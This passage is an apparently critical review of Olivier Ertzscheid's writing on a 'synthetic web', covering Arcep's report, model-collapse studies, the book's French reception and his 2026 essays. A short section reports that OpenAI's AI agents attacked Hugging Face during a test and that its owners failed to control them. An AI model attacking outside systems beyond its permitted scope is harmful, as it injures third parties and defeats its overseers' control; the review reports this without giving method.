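Arcep argues that people could lose their reasons to write and publish if they have fewer visitors and must compete with cheap synthetic content for the remaining attention. It presents this as a risk and has not measured it. In the same passage, the regulator cites Ertzscheid, who had announced the arrival of a "synthetic web" in *Le Monde* in October 2023. It recommends, among other measures, open technical standards for dealings between AI services and publishers, and fair terms for the use of publishers' content.

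Agreements between newspapers and AI companies may not bring many readers back. In tests for the report, three AI services gave few links to their media partners. When users didn't ask for a partner by name, partners accounted for 0% to 3% of the links in answers about current affairs. When users did, the figure was 3.5% to 12%, depending on the service. The testers advise caution, since some agreements may not have taken effect yet or may concern other products.

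How much writing disappears also depends on why people write. A household-tips site funded by advertising may close if half its readers leave, while Wikipedia may attract fewer new volunteers. In October 2026, the Canadian journal platform Érudit published an analysis of how generative AI affects its readership. LaLIST's *Effets de l'IA générative sur la consultation d'Érudit* (2026) pointed French librarians to it. Researchers publish to share results and advance their careers, rarely for advertising revenue, so even a steep fall in visits to Érudit might not reduce the number of articles for years.

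### Model collapse

Ertzscheid's loop of synthetic content and training data raises the possibility of model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models.

The simplest case uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Someone draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats. The standard fit (maximum likelihood) measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true average is. The fit therefore tends to underestimate the variance, and on average keeps 99/100 of it each round. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up. Rare values disappear first, because when none of the 100 numbers comes from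 the far end of the curve, the sample contains little information about that end for the next fit.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed something similar with text in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later generations got worse at predicting real text. The ninth generation, given an opening about medieval church towers, produced text about jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Synthetic text replaced the original articles in this experiment. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the originals in each round, the damage was much smaller.

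Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that nobody deletes the old web when new pages appear. In their experiments, each generation trained on the original data plus everything that earlier models had produced, and the models stopped getting worse. They also proved why in a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replaces real data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If synthetic data is added to the real data, each round contributes less error than the one before, in the pattern 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value.

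At a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in some models even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a larger training set from helping. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because an error can stay within bounds without shrinking. Also in 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and judged that several of the most dramatic scenarios are easy to avoid.

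Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested the question at a larger scale in October 2025 by training more than a thousand language models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did worse in many subjects. The experiment covered a single generation, so it can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

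Dolezal and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI's share of new sites had turned collapse from a theoretical risk into a practical concern for the first stage of training. They expect less trouble in the later stages, which mostly use data that developers produce for the purpose. They also write that it is unclear whether text from many different models does the same damage as a model's own output. Models have improved quickly while the web has filled with machine-written text. Because developers filter what they collect, this improvement shows that they can manage the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they trained on everything. Developers can also use archives from before 2022, though these don't cover anything that has happened since.

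## How the book was received in France and how Ertzscheid has extended it

A limited search of the web and the news in late 2026 found no review, interview or broadcast devoted to *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace*. Such a search could easily miss a school librarians' journal, a local radio programme or a review behind a paywall, so the result is weak evidence of how many people read or discussed the book.

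There is some evidence that people have read the book. Thomas Tari quoted its passage on the synthetic web in his 2025 lecture slides. The libraries of the French defence ministry list it under Dewey number 006.3, which is used for artificial intelligence, a term the publisher's summary calls improper. Arcep's report also cites Ertzscheid on the "synthetic web", but it cites his *Le Monde* article, which came out eight months before the book, so it is hard to separate the reception of the book from that of the phrase.

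The closest thing to a critical review is Gilles Rouet's criticism of an earlier Ertzscheid book, *Le monde selon Zuckerberg*. Rouet complained that some of its concepts were thinly developed, and the same could be said of the "linguistic class struggle", which the publisher's summary raises only as a question. Ertzscheid's 2026 posts partly address this kind of complaint, because in them he tries to turn striking phrases into something more systematic. He filed two of them under "HDR", the French qualification to supervise doctoral research, so he may be preparing a longer academic work.

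Other French critiques of AI make arguments close to Ertzscheid's. The philosopher Alombert describes language models as industrial automatic writing and warns of cultural sterilization, much as Ertzscheid describes the industrial production of documents and complains of "inertia". But she approaches the subject through the history of writing. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), she credits the philosopher Bernard Stiegler with the idea that philosophy began by asking what writing does to minds. She argues that digital technologies have now replaced alphabetic writing as the main means of recording, and that nobody can take for granted the habits of reading and writing on which philosophy depends. She is concerned with abilities that people may lose, whereas Ertzscheid mostly asks who owns the machines that write. The sociologist Dominique Boullier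 covers more ground in *Déshumanités numériques* (2025). According to Marshall's *La domination par l’IA* (2026), Boullier asks what becomes of people's capacity to think, judge, create and act when technical infrastructure, deregulated finance, probabilistic AI and the attention economy dominate. Boullier and Ertzscheid both connect statistical models with economic power, but Boullier points to finance, a cause that doesn't depend on what Zuckerberg or Musk wants. He also stresses how far societies lag behind technology in understanding and regulating it. Marshall remarks that language models had made further giant leaps in the ten months since Boullier's book came out, and Ertzscheid's book is more than a year older than Boullier's.

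### Google as Cronos

Ertzscheid titled his launch-day post on the French AI Overviews *Google AI Overviews : Cronos dévorant ses enfants ?* In Greek myth, Cronos swallows his children at birth because of a prophecy that one of them will overthrow him. The comparison is inexact because Google didn't create the websites and is younger than many of them, though many owe their growth to the readers it sent. It works best as a warning to Google, since a search engine that drives its sources out of business will have nothing new to summarize. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, compared seven French and six British news sites and found a severe general decline in traffic but no shock specific to the French launch.

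### From machine-written pages to the end of collectives

Two days before the Cronos post, the online journal AOC had published Ertzscheid's essay on AI and "the end of collectives", which he reposted on his blog that September. He opens by pointing out that the most powerful models of the moment, from the American company Anthropic, have names that mean "fable" and "myth". He then offers three readings of the company's name. It may simply describe the models as made by humans. It may be ironic, since the story told about the models is that they will surpass humanity. Or it may evoke "entropy", which he associates with unpredictable change.

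Much of the essay continues the book. Ertzscheid treats linguistic capitalism as long established and extends it to a "semiotic" capitalism of signs in general, which he had written about on the blog in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. He also argues that AI wears out language, images and meaning, which he calls a "principle of exhaustion". He attributes this more to the availability of computers than to their power, because he thinks people will end up computing everything they can.

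Ertzscheid illustrates this with "The Library of Babel", Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Each page has 40 lines of about 80 characters, so a book has about 410 × 40 × 80, or 1,312,000, characters. Each character is one of 25 symbols, so the library holds about 25^1,312,000 different books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. Ertzscheid says that generative AI has turned this fantasy into a possibility that people can activate.

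That is true in the sense that a user can now ask for almost any text and get it, but the library doesn't resemble how a model writes. Borges's shelves hold every string of characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish, whereas a language model gives nearly all of the probability to strings that resemble what people have already written. If AI exhausts language, it will therefore do so through repetition, the way people wear out a joke, rather than by using up the possible combinations. This weaker kind of exhaustion is close to the "inertia" of the 2024 book, and the same modest evidence from Dolezal and colleagues supports it.

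Ertzscheid's new claim is about collectives. He notes that critics usually discuss AI's environmental impact and the skills that individuals may lose. He thinks they have paid too little attention to how AI replaces the ways people coordinate. These include authority, rules and routines, mutual adjustment, negotiation, trust, and learning from one another, even through conflict.

Suppose a new employee at a town hall receives an unusual building application. She asks a colleague, who isn't sure and asks the supervisor. The two disagree about the rule, settle it and write a note for the next person. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets an answer in ten seconds, perhaps a better one, but her colleagues never discover that the rule is unclear, and nobody writes the note. Ertzscheid says, with a pun, that such exchanges now run as a *tâche de fond* (a background task) when they should be *le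 fond de la tâche* (the substance of the task).

Ertzscheid explains the habit with the availability heuristic, which doesn't quite fit. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, while he means that people turn to whatever is always at hand. The difference matters because a bias is a kind of mistake, and the employee in the example isn't making one. She saves time, and the missing note causes trouble for whoever has her job next. His argument is stronger without the claim of bias, since a group can lose its shared knowledge through a series of choices that are each sensible.

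It also ties the essay more closely to linguistic capitalism, because a question put to a chatbot instead of a public forum adds to what Frédéric Kaplan calls the linguistic capital of the chatbot's owner. Ertzscheid describes an "insincere" feedback loop in which people collectively teach the machines far more than each person can get back.

There is good evidence for one case, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where it was less capable at the time. Ertzscheid has this sort of documented mutual learning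 in mind. But programmers were unusually well placed to replace one another with a chatbot, and a forum of strangers is a looser collective than an office or a trade union. His claim that AI sometimes erases such coordination altogether, across all of social life, goes well beyond this evidence. People still organize, and he was himself writing about student protests in November 2026.

The essay also raises a problem for the last step of the book's argument. Ertzscheid draws on the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who argues that government by algorithm replaces political publics with calculated groups of people who behave alike. Members of a public can argue and make demands together, but people in a calculated group may not know that it exists. Marx expected factories to bring workers together so that they would recognize their common interests. If chatbots keep the people who depend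 on them apart, those people will find it much harder to act as a class in the linguistic class struggle.

### "Nécrotechnie" and the eleven limits

On 21 July 2026, the day after the AOC essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face during a test. Ertzscheid spent much of the summer writing about the consequences. In the resulting post, dated 6 September, he calls AI a *nécrotechnie*, a coinage meaning roughly "technology of death". The post first recounts the summer's events, then presents a model of eleven "anthropological informational limits" that he believes AI is crossing.

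Before discussing the model, Ertzscheid addresses a common argument among critics of the AI industry. They say that when a company calls its own product frightening, it may be trying to persuade investors that anything so dangerous must be powerful, and that only its builders can hope to control it. Ertzscheid thinks companies have often done this before a funding round, but he now calls the argument "consoling" and says it no longer holds after what happened in July.

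He is right about this case. The attack had a real victim outside OpenAI, and the publicity has been costly for the company. California sued it over the attack, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Still, the marketing argument combines two claims, that the danger is exaggerated and that the company gains from talking about it. The attack refutes only the first. A company can cause a real accident and then use it to argue that it needs more money for safety, so there is still reason to ask who benefits from an alarming announcement.

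The change of mind also affects the book's picture of what these programs are. A reader in 2024 could share Ertzscheid's worry about mass-produced documents and still think of the machines as elaborate printing presses. Agents that attack another company's systems do more than produce documents, and it matters little to that company whether they understand the words they use. In the book, the danger came mainly from the machines' owners, but by September 2026 Ertzscheid was also worried about machines that their owners had failed to control. Both worries can be justified, but they call for different remedies. Public ownership of the models might address the first but would do nothing by itself about the second.

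Ertzscheid says that what happened in July crossed an "entropic" limit, turning the pun from the AOC essay into a serious claim. His deliberately simplified definition of entropy is a basic disorder that people try to control by adding information. Information theory defines it precisely, as a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice between "read", "cry" and "sing" in the earlier example has about 1.08 bits, and only about 0.55 at the lower temperature.

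By this measure, a web that fills up with safe, likely phrases loses entropy, meaning it becomes less disordered. So the book's complaint about inertia and the September post's alarm about chaos conflict if both concern the same thing, but they can concern different things. A model's prose can become more predictable while its behaviour becomes less predictable once it can act on other computers. The word "entropy" alone doesn't make clear which of the two has crossed a limit.

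The talk of limits recalls the planetary boundaries, a framework in which Earth scientists have since 2009 set thresholds for nine processes such as climate change and the loss of species. Ertzscheid filed the post under "information ecology", among other headings. The framework is useful because each boundary is tied to something measurable. For carbon dioxide in the air, the scientists put the threshold at 350 parts per million, and the level is now well above 400. Checking whether AI has crossed an informational limit would require a comparable quantity. Some of Ertzscheid's worries have obvious measures, such as the share of pages that machines write or the number of questions people still ask each other in public, but it is much harder to think of one for the exhaustion of meaning.

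In the post's title, he sums up the situation for hurried readers by saying that AI's toothpaste is out of the tube and will be very hard to put back. This is gloomier than the question at the end of the summary of his 2024 book, because people who depend on the owners of an industry can still organize, bargain or vote for different rules without having to undo the technology.
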